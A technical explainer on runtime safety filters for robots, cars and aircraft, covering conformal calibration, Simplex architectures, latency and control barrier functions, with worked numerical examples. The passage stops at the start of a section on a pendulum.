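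With 199 held-out hazards and a 5% miss rate, k is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the threshold is the 10th smallest score. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution as the other 199, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. The filter misses the new hazard only if its score is below the threshold, which would make it one of the ten lowest. The probability of this is at most 10/200, or 5%.

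The argument works for any scoring method, however poor, but the 5% miss rate is an average over possible sets of calibration data. A designer who happens to collect unusual hazards will get a worse threshold. With 199 hazards, about one calibration set in ten would give a true miss rate above 7%.

Low miss rates also need a lot of data, because k must be at least 1. A 5% miss rate needs at least 19 hazards, and a one-in-a-million miss rate needs at least 999,999.

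The calibration hazards must also resemble those the filter will encounter. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for future work. The guarantee also does not cover false alarms. The least restrictive of the three learned filters they compared refused 11% of safe actions at a miss rate of 5%, and 28% at a miss rate of 0.2%.

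The same method can set the size of a forecast region. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) uses it to forecast moving obstacles for a robot that balances on a ball. The designers measure how far past predictions were from the true positions, then draw a circle around each new prediction. With 199 recorded trajectories and a 5% miss rate, the circle's radius is the 190th smallest error. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar threshold as a safety margin when planning with an imperfect model of the robot itself.

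The *Safe-Ballbot* guarantee applies separately to each time step of the forecast. To keep the chance that the true state falls outside the radius at any of ten steps to at most 5%, the designers can calibrate each step at 0.5%. With 199 trajectories, the radius at each step is then the largest error in the data for that step.

### An experiment on human motion

Thumm and colleagues tested whether calibrated forecasts could replace the ISO 13855 assumption for a robot arm working near a person. Their system uses two cameras to estimate the positions of 13 of the person's joints, predicts those positions for the next 0.4 seconds, and draws a sphere around each prediction. A checker called SARA shield then tests whether the robot could follow its intended path for one step and then stop without entering the region the person might occupy.

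They calibrated the spheres to miss a joint 0.01% of the time and tested them on recordings from the Human3.6M motion dataset. To estimate the danger to a person, they placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times.

| Forecast | Median volume (m³) | Joint positions missed | Dangerous failures in simulation | Upper bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
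| ISO 13855, 2.0 m/s in any direction | 0.686 | 0.0005% | 0 | 0.00000016 |
| Calibrated for each joint and time | 0.090 | 0.016% | 4 | 0.00000095 |
| Calibrated for the whole motion | 0.413 | 0.0001% | 0 | 0.00000002 |
| Uncalibrated normal distribution | 0.011 | 0.68% | 24,722 | 0.016 |

The spheres calibrated for each joint and time had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than that of the ISO regions, which would give the robot more room to work, but they missed joints about 30 times as often. Their miss rate was also slightly above the 0.01% target, perhaps because the calibration and test recordings came from different people. The uncalibrated forecast, which assumed normally distributed errors, had a miss rate nearly 70 times its target.

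Calibrating for the whole motion at once (third row) gave the lowest miss rate and a smaller median volume than the ISO region. However, the largest 5% of the calibrated regions exceeded 6.3 cubic metres, compared with 3.2 for ISO.

The safety target was fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and the smaller spheres met it only narrowly. The bound has a confidence level of 99.999%, but it applies only to the simulated conditions, in which a person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour. The test also excluded movements faster than 2.0 metres per second, which are impossible under the ISO model. Thumm and colleagues say that certification requires both meeting the target and having backup hardware, which their system lacks.

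### The freezing-robot problem

A forecast can be so conservative that the robot cannot do its job. If every pedestrian might walk at 2.0 metres per second in any direction, then after two seconds each could be anywhere in a circle of about 50 square metres. Two such circles could cover most of a room 10 metres square. A robot that must avoid every possible position will find no acceptable path through the crowd, so it will stand still or wander. Roboticists call this the freezing-robot problem.

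Computing the reachable sets more accurately would not solve this problem. It would reduce the excess size caused by the wrapping effect, but here even the exact sets fill the room. The only way to shrink them is to assume a narrower range of what people might do.

One response is to adapt the bounds to observed behaviour. A car can assume that other drivers will obey traffic rules until one breaks a rule. A robot can compare its predictions with what pedestrians do and use narrower bounds while the predictions are accurate.

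*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of conformal calibration that updates during operation. After each prediction, the robot checks whether the pedestrians stayed within the bound. It widens the bound if they did not and narrows it slightly if they did. With a target miss rate of 5%, the basic widening step is 19 times as large as the narrowing step, so the bound settles where about one prediction in twenty misses. A further term corrects for misses that have built up over time.

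Guo and colleagues tested this in a simulated area 10 metres square with 4 to 12 pedestrians, running each method ten times in each setting. One competing planner also used adaptive bounds but treated them as strict limits on its path. Against an oncoming crowd of eight, it took an average of 102 seconds and never succeeded because it ran out of time. Their robot took 39 seconds and succeeded in 90% of runs, with no collisions.

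Another test examined bounds that grew too large. When pedestrian behaviour changed, an older adaptive method repeatedly widened its bounds to infinity, and its robot reached the goal in 20% of runs. The new method reached it in every run and took half the time. However, its collision rate was 20%, compared with 10% for the older method. A collision meant coming closer to a pedestrian than a set distance. With so few runs, this difference could be chance, but the test does not show that bounds can be narrowed without causing more collisions.

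Adaptive bounds do not provide a guarantee for each moment. Guo and colleagues prove a limit only on how often the robot comes too close to people on average over a long period, so a long safe period can offset several failures in a row. The bounds are also narrowest after people have behaved predictably for a while, so they offer the least protection if somebody suddenly changes direction. Hsu and colleagues note that adaptive filters usually lose their all-time safety guarantee unless designers make further assumptions about human behaviour.

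The proof of the Safety Filter Theorem shows why, since it relies on the backup controller's plan staying valid from one cycle to the next, which requires the bounds to stay the same or narrow. If they widen, a state that was recoverable in the last cycle may no longer be recoverable, even if the car or robot has followed its plan exactly. Guo and colleagues allow for this by counting the cycles in which no available action passes the check and adding that count to the limit on the robot's average failure rate. In those cycles, the robot brakes without any assurance that braking is safe.

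## Blocking or delaying an action: switching to a backup controller

When a checker blocks an action, the machine still needs a command in the same cycle. In the Simplex architecture, a backup controller that runs alongside the primary controller supplies this command. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the design in the 1990s so that factories could replace control software without stopping production.

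### Upgrading software on a running machine

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) illustrates the problem with a story from industry. A research department found a change to a production process that improved yield and quality in a pilot plant, but the factory never adopted it. The technician who wrote the control programs had left the company, and the last attempt to modify them had shut down the whole process.

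Engineers often protect against computer faults by running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote, but this does not help with upgrades. If they upgrade a minority of the copies, the old version always outvotes the new one. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues proposed running different controllers that need not agree, as long as each meets the safety requirements. They compare this to an airliner's oxygen masks and pressurised cabin, which work differently but can both keep the passengers alive.

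*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) presented the design as a general way to make complex software more reliable. He divides a control system into a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance subsystem that is simple enough for formal methods. One of his examples is the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated new controller and an older one based on the 747's.

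A Simplex system consists of the machine, the two controllers, a monitor that tests the forecast, and decision logic that sends one of the two controllers' commands to the machine. In the traditional design, engineers verify everything except the primary controller in advance.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe nested systems, in which each layer of an aircraft's control software has its own monitor and backup. One layer keeps the aircraft stable, while others check the guidance commands, the waypoints and the assignment of mission tasks.

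The design originally dealt with software faults. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical faults can change how the machine responds, so a backup designed for the healthy machine may no longer work. Their variant addresses both kinds of fault together.

### Two switching algorithms

Hobbs and colleagues give two standard algorithms for the switch. The region-based filter uses the explicit test, with a stored safe set that is invariant under the backup controller. In each cycle it takes the current state x and the proposed action u, and does the following:

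1. Compute the next state, f(x, u).
2. If the next state is in the safe set, send u.
3. Otherwise, send the backup controller's action for the current state x.

The simulation-based filter uses the implicit test instead:

1. Compute the next state, f(x, u).
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state for N cycles.
3. If the simulated path avoids the failure set and ends in the terminal set, send u.
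4. Otherwise, send the backup controller's action for the current state x.

Hobbs and colleagues run both filters on the car-and-wall example, with a primary controller that always demands full acceleration. If the car starts at rest 2.0 metres from the wall, the region-based filter allows 14 cycles of acceleration, after which the car is 1.02 metres away and moving at 1.4 metres per second. After a 15th cycle, the car would be 0.875 metres from the wall but would need 1.125 metres to stop, so the filter sends the braking command instead.

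The primary controller keeps commanding acceleration, and the filter blocks each command until the car has slowed to 0.1 metres per second, 4.5 centimetres from the wall. At that speed another cycle of acceleration is safe, so the filter allows it. The car then creeps forward and stops exactly at the wall.

Engineers often switch slightly early to leave a buffer between the switching point and the edge of the safe set. If h is the function that is non-negative on the safe set, the backup takes over when h falls below a small positive threshold. (The inequality in Hobbs and colleagues' displayed conditions appears to be reversed, but their explanation and algorithms match this description.) As with rest states, Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup that pulls the system back out of the buffer.

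The simulation-based filter can use an elaborate backup controller. In one simulation, a 50-kilogram spacecraft manoeuvres near another and must stay at least half a kilometre away from it. The backup controller solves an optimisation problem to find a path to an orbit that the spacecraft can follow safely with its engines off. If the solver finds a path from the forecast state, the filter permits the proposed action.

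### Chatter and the return of control

Both algorithms are unlatched, meaning the primary controller regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the check. This can make the system switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chatter.

Suppose the car's checker uses the smaller safe set v² ≤ d as a buffer, while the backup still brakes at full strength. The car is 2.0 metres from the wall and moving at 1.4 metres per second, and the primary controller always proposes coasting.

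| Cycle | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Speed² | Distance after coasting (m) | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 1.860 | Brake |
| 2 | 1.865 | 1.3 | 1.69 | 1.735 | Coast |
| 3 | 1.735 | 1.3 | 1.69 | 1.605 | Brake |
| 4 | 1.610 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.490 | Coast |

Each cycle of full braking gains enough room for one cycle of coasting. The brakes come fully on seven times in 1.4 seconds as this pattern repeats. The car stays safe throughout, but chatter like this can wear out the actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant.

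One remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. If the backup keeps control until v² ≤ d/2, the same car brakes continuously for 0.6 seconds and then coasts for 0.8 seconds before the backup intervenes again.

Hysteresis is a simple case of a latched design, in which the backup keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition. The condition might be a fixed time, a particular position or a decision by a human operator. Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft, holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other systems require a person to supervise a computer reset before the primary controller can resume, which makes sense if the primary controller has crashed.

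Latching preserves the safety guarantee because the backup can keep the system safe for as long as it has control, and the primary controller's first action after release still has to pass the check. However, latching may lock out the primary controller even after its proposals have become safe again.

Engineers can also blend the two commands, giving the backup command more weight as the system approaches the edge of the safe set. Jäger and colleagues warn that blending is hard to certify, partly because the two commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average command steers straight at it. The barrier filters in the next section smooth the correction differently.

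### Black-Box Simplex

Traditional Simplex requires a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance, which may be impossible if the backup is a neural network or solves a difficult optimisation problem in every cycle. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the backup's plans at run time and keeping the last plan that passed. Each cycle works as follows:

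1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the primary controller's command.
3. The decision module tests whether the sequence is permanently safe, meaning that the system would stay safe throughout the sequence and forever after if it kept repeating the last command.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the one in storage. If not, the old one stays.
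5. The decision module sends the first command of the stored sequence to the machine and removes it from storage, unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the car is 2.0 metres from the wall at 1.9 metres per second and the primary controller proposes coasting. The backup controller offers a sequence of one coasting command, 19 braking commands and a final command to hold still. The sequence passes, so the car coasts for one cycle. The primary controller proposes coasting again, but this time no sequence that begins with coasting is safe. The decision module therefore sends the first of the 19 stored braking commands. If neither controller offers anything acceptable after that, the car follows the stored sequence and stops half a centimetre from the wall.

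Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided it starts with a permanently safe sequence in storage and the decision module accepts only sequences of that kind. A module that rejected everything would meet this condition, so they also prove a result about performance. The primary controller's commands always go through if three things are true:

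- every command it proposes leaves some way to recover;
- the backup controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists;
- the decision module accepts every safe sequence.

The stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so it cannot correct for disturbances as a feedback controller would. When Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty to the robots' measured speeds, the sets of possible positions kept widening along the plan. A longer plan therefore needs more free space around it to pass the check.

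#### Simulated robots

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots that start at rest around a circle with a radius of 10 units. Each robot has to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another. Both controllers plan ten 0.3-second steps ahead. The primary controller steers the robots towards their targets, while the backup is designed only to move them out of the circle. The researchers deliberately weakened some versions of the controllers by stopping their optimisation early.

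In a run with seven robots, the backup controller proposed an unsafe plan at the 11th step. The decision module rejected it and followed the stored plan from the previous step, which brought every robot out safely. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten proposals and returned control to the primary controller each time. All 12 robots reached their targets, and no two came within 1.724 units of each other.

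The test for permanent safety has a gap. At the end of a plan, the decision module checks that the robots' straight-line paths do not cross. This rules out two robots reaching the same point, but robots moving in opposite directions on parallel lines one unit apart could still pass within 1.7 units of each other. A backup that sends the robots outwards from the centre makes this unlikely, but the safety proof requires a test that excludes it.

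The check was fast enough to account for uncertainty. For seven robots with 28 state variables in total, computing the reachable sets took about 1.5 milliseconds with measurement errors and 2 milliseconds with disturbances at every step.

#### Simulated F-16 aircraft

The second study used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter with 16 state variables per aircraft. The aircraft start around a large circle, and the primary controller flies them all straight across it, which would make them collide in the middle. The backup is a set of neural networks that compress the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original table was hundreds of gigabytes. Most analysis of ACAS Xu has covered only two aircraft at a time.

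For comparison, Mehmood and colleagues also ran the neural networks without checking their plans. A separation below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision, and the decision module required at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres).

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone (ft) | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
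| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the neural networks sent the aircraft on much wider detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes and intervened only as much as the separation rule required. With 15 aircraft, the flight paths formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

These simulations had no disturbances or model error, so a margin of half a foot was enough. They also don't show whether the check could run in real time. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating 15 aircraft one after another for a minute of flight would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose new commands every two seconds.

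### Retraining the primary controller and adding backups

An earlier design, Neural Simplex, used a neural network as the primary controller and retrained it during operation. When the network proposed an action that forced a switch to the backup controller, the system used the episode to improve the network and later returned control to it. Retraining was meant to reduce the number of interventions and did not affect the safety proof. Unlike Black-Box Simplex, Neural Simplex needed a backup that engineers had verified in advance.

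In October 2026, Jäger and colleagues published a design with several verified backup controllers. The checker forecasts the result of the primary controller's action and permits the action if at least one backup could recover from that result. It tries the backups in order of recovery time and saves the first one that qualifies. If no backup qualifies for a later action, the saved backup takes over.

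During a recovery, the system may move to a faster backup once the state is inside that backup's certified region. It never moves to a slower one, which limits the number of switches in a recovery and prevents the system from switching back and forth between backups. Control returns to the primary controller when the state is well inside a core region that the backup can keep the system in. In the published algorithm, the primary controller's first action after the return goes to the motors unchecked, so safety in that cycle depends on the state's distance from the edge of the certified region.

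Jäger and colleagues tested the design on a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The simulations used the same equations as the proofs. The robot had two backups, a slower one that drove at up to 1.0 metre per second and recovered from a wider range of states, and a faster one that drove at up to 1.5. In each run, they reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds. With both backups available, the robot stayed within the limit in all 1,000 runs. On average, the primary controller kept control until the robot was 0.44 metres off the path, compared with 0.41 with only the slower backup and 0.39 with only the faster one.

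The physical robot was less forgiving. The researchers drove it around circles of three different sizes and injected steering faults. They varied how far ahead the checker forecast the effect of the primary controller's action before testing whether a backup could recover. This table adds up the results for the three circles:

| Forecast length (s) | Slower backup: violations / interventions | Faster backup: violations / interventions | Both backups: violations / interventions |
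|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 / 16 | 9 / 20 | 8 / 12 |
| 0.25 | 13 / 24 | 14 / 18 | 9 / 16 |
| 0.50 | 0 / 41 | 0 / 45 | 3 / 43 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 25 | 0 / 21 | 0 / 24 |

A forecast of one 0.05-second cycle was enough in the idealised simulations, but the physical robot strayed up to 11 metres from its path. A longer forecast compensates for effects the proofs did not cover, such as wheel slip, by making the checker intervene earlier. Jäger and colleagues found the right length by experiment, so the proofs do not cover that either. The three violations with a half-second forecast occurred only with both backups, when the system switched to the faster one during a recovery. Using both backups, which gave the primary controller more freedom in simulation, therefore required a larger margin on the physical robot.

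The researchers then used a 0.6-second forecast to protect a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The backups intervened briefly about once per run, not counting interventions at the start and finish.

### Waiting is also an action

A checker may need to delay an action until it has a better measurement or a person's approval. The machine keeps moving in the meantime, so the checker must first make sure that waiting is safe. If the car coasts while it waits, a delay of T seconds is safe only if

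vT + v²/2 ≤ d.

At 2.0 metres from the wall and 1.9 metres per second, the longest safe delay is 0.103 seconds. The car can coast for one 0.1-second cycle, but coasting for a full second would leave it 10 centimetres from the wall when it needs 1.805 metres to stop. At 1 metre per second from the same distance, the limit is 1.5 seconds, and a stationary car can wait indefinitely. A system that needs a long delay may therefore have to let the backup controller stop it safely first.

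The checker also has to repeat its test after the delay. The car's proposal to coast passes at 2.0 metres and fails one cycle later, so an approval based on the earlier state is no longer valid.

### Latency and deadlines

It takes time for the sensors to report the state, the check to run and the brakes to respond. If these delays add up to τ seconds and the car coasts during them, it needs v²/2 + vτ metres to stop.

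| Total lag (s) | Stopping distance from 1.9 m/s (m) | Highest safe speed 2.0 m from the wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.805 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.995 | 1.90 |
| 0.15 | 2.090 | 1.86 |

With a lag of 0.15 seconds, a car that is 2.0 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1.9 metres per second can no longer avoid hitting it. A checker that ignored the lag would classify the same state as safe, with almost 20 centimetres to spare. Designers can account for the lag by starting the forecast from the state the car will be in when the new command takes effect, taking into account any commands already on their way to the motors.

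This works only if the lag has an upper limit. The 1995 version of Simplex used rate-monotonic scheduling, which gives the highest priority to the programs that run most often. Suppose n independent programs share a processor, and program i needs at most Cᵢ seconds of processor time every Tᵢ seconds. They will all meet their deadlines if

C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1).

For two programs the limit is about 83% of the processor's time. It falls towards 69% as the number of programs grows.

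Each C must be a worst-case time, which is hard to establish from measurements. In Jäger and colleagues' tests on the physical robot, the slowest of 81,749 checks took nearly 150 times as long as the average. It still used less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond control cycle, but the measurements don't rule out a slower one. The researchers say the design needs a formal timing analysis.

If the check misses its deadline, the system can send the next command from a stored safe sequence, or the backup controller's command if it computed that before starting the check. An unfinished check then has the same effect as a refusal, so a slow computer causes more interventions but does not make the system unsafe. Repeating the previous command can be dangerous, as it would be if the car coasted for a second cycle, and sending the primary controller's unchecked command would defeat the purpose of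 the check.

Mehmood and colleagues apply the same rule to controllers that stop responding, for example because of an infinite loop. They also suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one cannot stop the decision module.

### Delaying a protective action

Delaying the primary controller's action is safe if the backup can protect the system in the meantime, but delaying the backup's action lets the machine continue towards the danger. This happened in March 2018, when an Uber automated test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

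According to the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the vehicle was travelling at 45 miles per hour when its system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* explains that the system treated her as a new object each time the classification changed, so it lost the record of her earlier movement.

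The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the situation exceeded its design specifications for avoiding a crash by braking, and the design did not allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. It relied on the human operator to take control. Uber's engineers had also added a feature called "action suppression", which delayed planned braking for one second while the system alerted the operator. IEEE Spectrum reports that it was meant to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

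The operator had been watching a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the vehicle struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The vehicle's factory-installed collision-avoidance system could not intervene either, because it was designed to switch off during automated testing.

A rough calculation shows how much one second can matter. Suppose the brakes took 0.4 seconds to respond and then slowed the vehicle by 7 metres per second every second. These values are illustrative, not the investigators'. Braking ordered 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed from 39 to about 23 miles per hour, while braking ordered a second later would not have reduced it.

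False alarms are a problem for automatic braking because a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. A designer can include a second of confirmation time if the forecast counts it as part of the lag, so that the process starts earlier. At 45 miles per hour, this requires about 20 more metres. In the car and wall example, a one-second lag would increase the stopping distance from 1.805 to 3.705 metres.

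The same applies when the backup controller is a person. The forecast has to allow for the time the operator needs to notice the alert, understand the situation and act. Someone also has to make sure the operator is paying attention. The NTSB found that Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles and rarely checked whether the remaining one followed its procedures.

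## Modifying an action: barrier functions and predictive filters

Switching discards an entire proposed action, even when a small change would make it safe. Suppose a robot takes speed commands and is 0.3 metres from a wall. Its primary controller proposes moving at 0.5 metres per second towards the wall and 0.8 along it. If the rule allows at most 0.3 metres per second towards the wall at this distance, a switching filter that applies the brakes stops both motions, whereas a correcting filter only reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.3.

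A correcting filter picks the action closest to the proposal from those that pass the check. It usually measures closeness by summing the squared changes in the action's components. If the components have different units, as steering and braking do, the designer has to choose how to weight them relative to each other.

### Control barrier functions

To find the closest permitted action, the filter needs a rule that determines which actions are permitted in the current state, and a control barrier function provides one. According to Hsu and colleagues, Wieland and co-workers first developed the idea, and Ames and co-workers refined it, applying it to adaptive cruise control in 2014.

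As before, h is a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. At the edge of the set, where h is zero, the system stays inside if h does not decrease. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this condition is of little practical use alone, because the edge has no volume and a filter that waited for the state to reach it would act too late. The barrier condition therefore applies throughout the set:

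dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The number α is positive, with units of one over seconds. Far inside the set h is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. Near the edge h must fall slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. (Designers can replace αh with any function of h that is zero at zero and strictly increasing.)

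The function h is a control barrier function only if every state in the set has at least one action that the hardware can perform and that satisfies the condition. Without this requirement, the machine might reach a state where none of the actions it can perform satisfy the condition.

For many machines the rate of change of the state is linear in the action, so that dx/dt = a(x) + b(x)u. Here a(x) is how the state changes when the action is zero, and b(x) is the effect of each unit of action. The filter then solves this problem in every cycle:

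minimise ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·a(x) + ∇h(x)·b(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0, with u within the hardware limits.

- u_des is the primary controller's proposed action, and u is the action that the filter will send.
- ‖u − u_des‖² is the squared size of the change. It is zero if the filter leaves the proposal alone.
- ∇h(x) lists how fast h changes with each state variable.
- ∇h(x)·a(x) is the rate at which h would change with zero action.
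- ∇h(x)·b(x)u is the action's contribution to that rate.
- αh(x) is the fastest decrease that the condition allows.

This is a quadratic program, meaning it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Standard software solves small ones quickly and finds a solution whenever there is one.

### The barrier filter on the car

For a car approaching the wall, h = 2d − v² is the function from the earlier sections. Distance falls at the rate v and speed rises at the rate u, so

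dh/dt = −2v − 2vu = −2v(1 + u),

and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ αh/(2v) − 1.

Full braking (u = −1) makes dh/dt zero. This satisfies the condition in every safe state, so h is a valid control barrier function.

At 2.0 metres from the wall and 1.9 metres per second, h is 0.39. The permitted acceleration depends heavily on α:

| α (per second) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | h after 0.1 s at that acceleration |
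|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | 0.352 |
| 5 | −0.49 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.026 | −0.0003 |
| 20 | 1 (no restriction) | −0.39 |

If the primary controller proposes coasting, the filter with α = 1 brakes at 90% strength, although the switching filter would have allowed coasting. With α = 10, coasting passes unchanged. A small α makes the filter intervene early and gently, while a large α delays intervention until the car is near the limit.

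In the last two rows, h ends up negative even though the condition is supposed to guarantee safety. The guarantee assumes that the filter adjusts the action continuously, but a digital filter computes a limit at the start of each cycle and holds the action for 0.1 seconds. During that time, the car gets closer to the wall and the true limit falls. For a cycle of that length, the highest acceleration that leaves the car able to stop is 0.0256 metres per second squared. The filter with α = 10 allows 0.0263, so the car would hit the wall at about 1.6 centimetres per second. With α = 20, it would hit at 0.6 metres per second.

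Hsu and colleagues require α to be less than one divided by the cycle length, which here means less than 10. However, they note that their proof neglects the error from treating dh/dt as constant during a cycle. This error can matter. Suppose α is 9 and the car is 7.5 centimetres from the wall, moving at 0.22 metres per second. The filter permits full acceleration, and one cycle later the car is 4.8 centimetres away but needs 5.1 centimetres to stop. Practical filters usually add a small positive margin to the condition to account for this error.

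Designers can also write the condition for whole cycles, as Schoellig and colleagues do:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(current state), with γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 1, this gives the exact limit of 0.0256 for the car. It still depends on an accurate forecast, and it covers only the ends of cycles unless the designer shows that h cannot fall below zero between them. If the next state depends on the action in a complicated way, the filter may have to solve a harder problem than a quadratic program.

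### When the action does not appear in the condition

A natural choice for h would be the distance to the wall, which is non-negative exactly when the car has not crashed. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on u, so the barrier condition puts no limit on the acceleration.

Higher-order barrier functions deal with this by applying the condition repeatedly until the action appears. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, define a sequence that starts with h and adds a new function at each step, equal to the rate of change of the previous one plus a constant times the previous one. For the car, with both constants equal to 1, the first step gives d − v, which must stay non-negative. The second gives

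u ≤ d − 2v.

This rule can fail because its construction ignores the limit on braking. At 2.0 metres from the wall and 1.9 metres per second, it requires u ≤ −1.8, almost twice what the brakes can deliver. The filter therefore has no solution, even though the state satisfies d − v ≥ 0 and the car could still stop in time. Setting the first constant to 0.5 makes the rule valid for speeds up to 2 metres per second, but at 2 metres from the wall it then caps the speed at 1 metre per second, half the true safe limit.

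The derivatives also become long and easy to get wrong on larger machines. Ravaioli and colleagues published software that computes them automatically. The user supplies the model, hardware limits, barrier functions and their constants, and the program builds the filter. They demonstrated it in a simulation of several spacecraft inspecting another. Somebody still has to find the barrier functions and prove that each one is valid.

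### Planning a whole recovery

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the safe set. In every cycle it looks for a complete recovery plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed such a filter so that a learning program could experiment on a machine without breaking its safety limits. If f is the model, the simplest version chooses N actions u₀, u₁, …, u₍N−1₎ to

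minimise ‖u₀ − u_des‖

subject to these conditions:

- the plan starts from the current state, and each later state follows from the model, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ);
- no planned state is in the failure set, and every action is within the hardware limits;
- the last state, x_N, is in a terminal set from which a known controller can keep the system safe.

The predictive filter sends u₀ to the machine and makes a new plan in the next cycle. The simulation-based Simplex filter tries only the primary controller's action followed by the backup's. The predictive filter searches over every action in the plan, so it can choose an action between the two.

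If the car is 2.0 metres from the wall at 1.9 metres per second and the primary controller proposes full acceleration, the filter returns 0.0256 metres per second squared, the exact limit. The rest of the plan is full braking. The plan must be at least 21 cycles long to allow this acceleration. With 20 cycles, the filter would return zero, because 19 cycles of braking remove only 1.9 metres per second and the car could not stop within the plan if it sped up at all.

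### Why one plan leads to another

If the model is exact, the first action takes the system to the planned state x₁. The rest of the plan is still valid there, as with the simulated recoveries earlier, and if the terminal set is invariant under its controller, adding one more action from that controller brings the plan back to N steps. The filter therefore always has at least this plan, though it may find a better one. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, and it means that once the filter has a first plan, it can keep the system safe for all time.

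Wabersich and Zeilinger require slightly less of the terminal controller. It must prevent failure, but it may let the system leave the terminal set. The filter is then no longer guaranteed to find a new N-step plan. If it can't find one, it solves the problem again with N − 1 steps, for which the rest of the old plan is always a solution. If it still can't find an N-step plan in later cycles, it shortens the plan by a step each cycle until the system reaches the terminal set, where the terminal controller takes over.

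#### Allowing for disturbances

With wind or model error, the system does not arrive exactly at x₁, and the rest of the old plan might now pass through the failure set. The filter prevents this by keeping its plans further from the limits than necessary, with a margin that grows along the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger reduce every limit by a fraction εᵢ at step i, where

ε₀ = 0 and εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ + ε√(ρⁱ).

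The number ε sets how much error is allowed in one cycle, and ρ, which is less than 1, describes how well feedback can correct an error. In each cycle, a suitable controller could reduce the distance from the planned path to about √ρ times its previous value.

The margins make the next plan possible. When the filter replans, step i + 1 of the old plan becomes step i of the new one, so its limit loosens by ε√(ρⁱ). An error made in this cycle will have shrunk to about that size by the time the system reaches that step, so the looser limit leaves enough room for a plan that steers back towards the old one. The filter never has to compute the controller that does this steering, as long as one is known to exist.

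Longer plans need larger margins. In their simulation, Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99 with plans of 20 steps. The margin is 2% after one step, 20% after ten and 38% at the end. With the same values, a plan of 58 steps would have a margin above 100%, leaving no permitted states.

Tube-based planning handles disturbances in a similar way. The filter plans a path for an undisturbed system and surrounds it with a tube that contains every possible deviation. The whole tube must avoid the failure set and end in the terminal set. The filter also reserves part of the available action for corrections. For example, if a slope can accelerate the car by up to 0.1 metres per second squared, the plan may use only 90% of the braking force, leaving 10% to counteract the slope. Wabersich and Zeilinger say that this approach tends to be harder to compute or more cautious than their own.

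#### The pendulum

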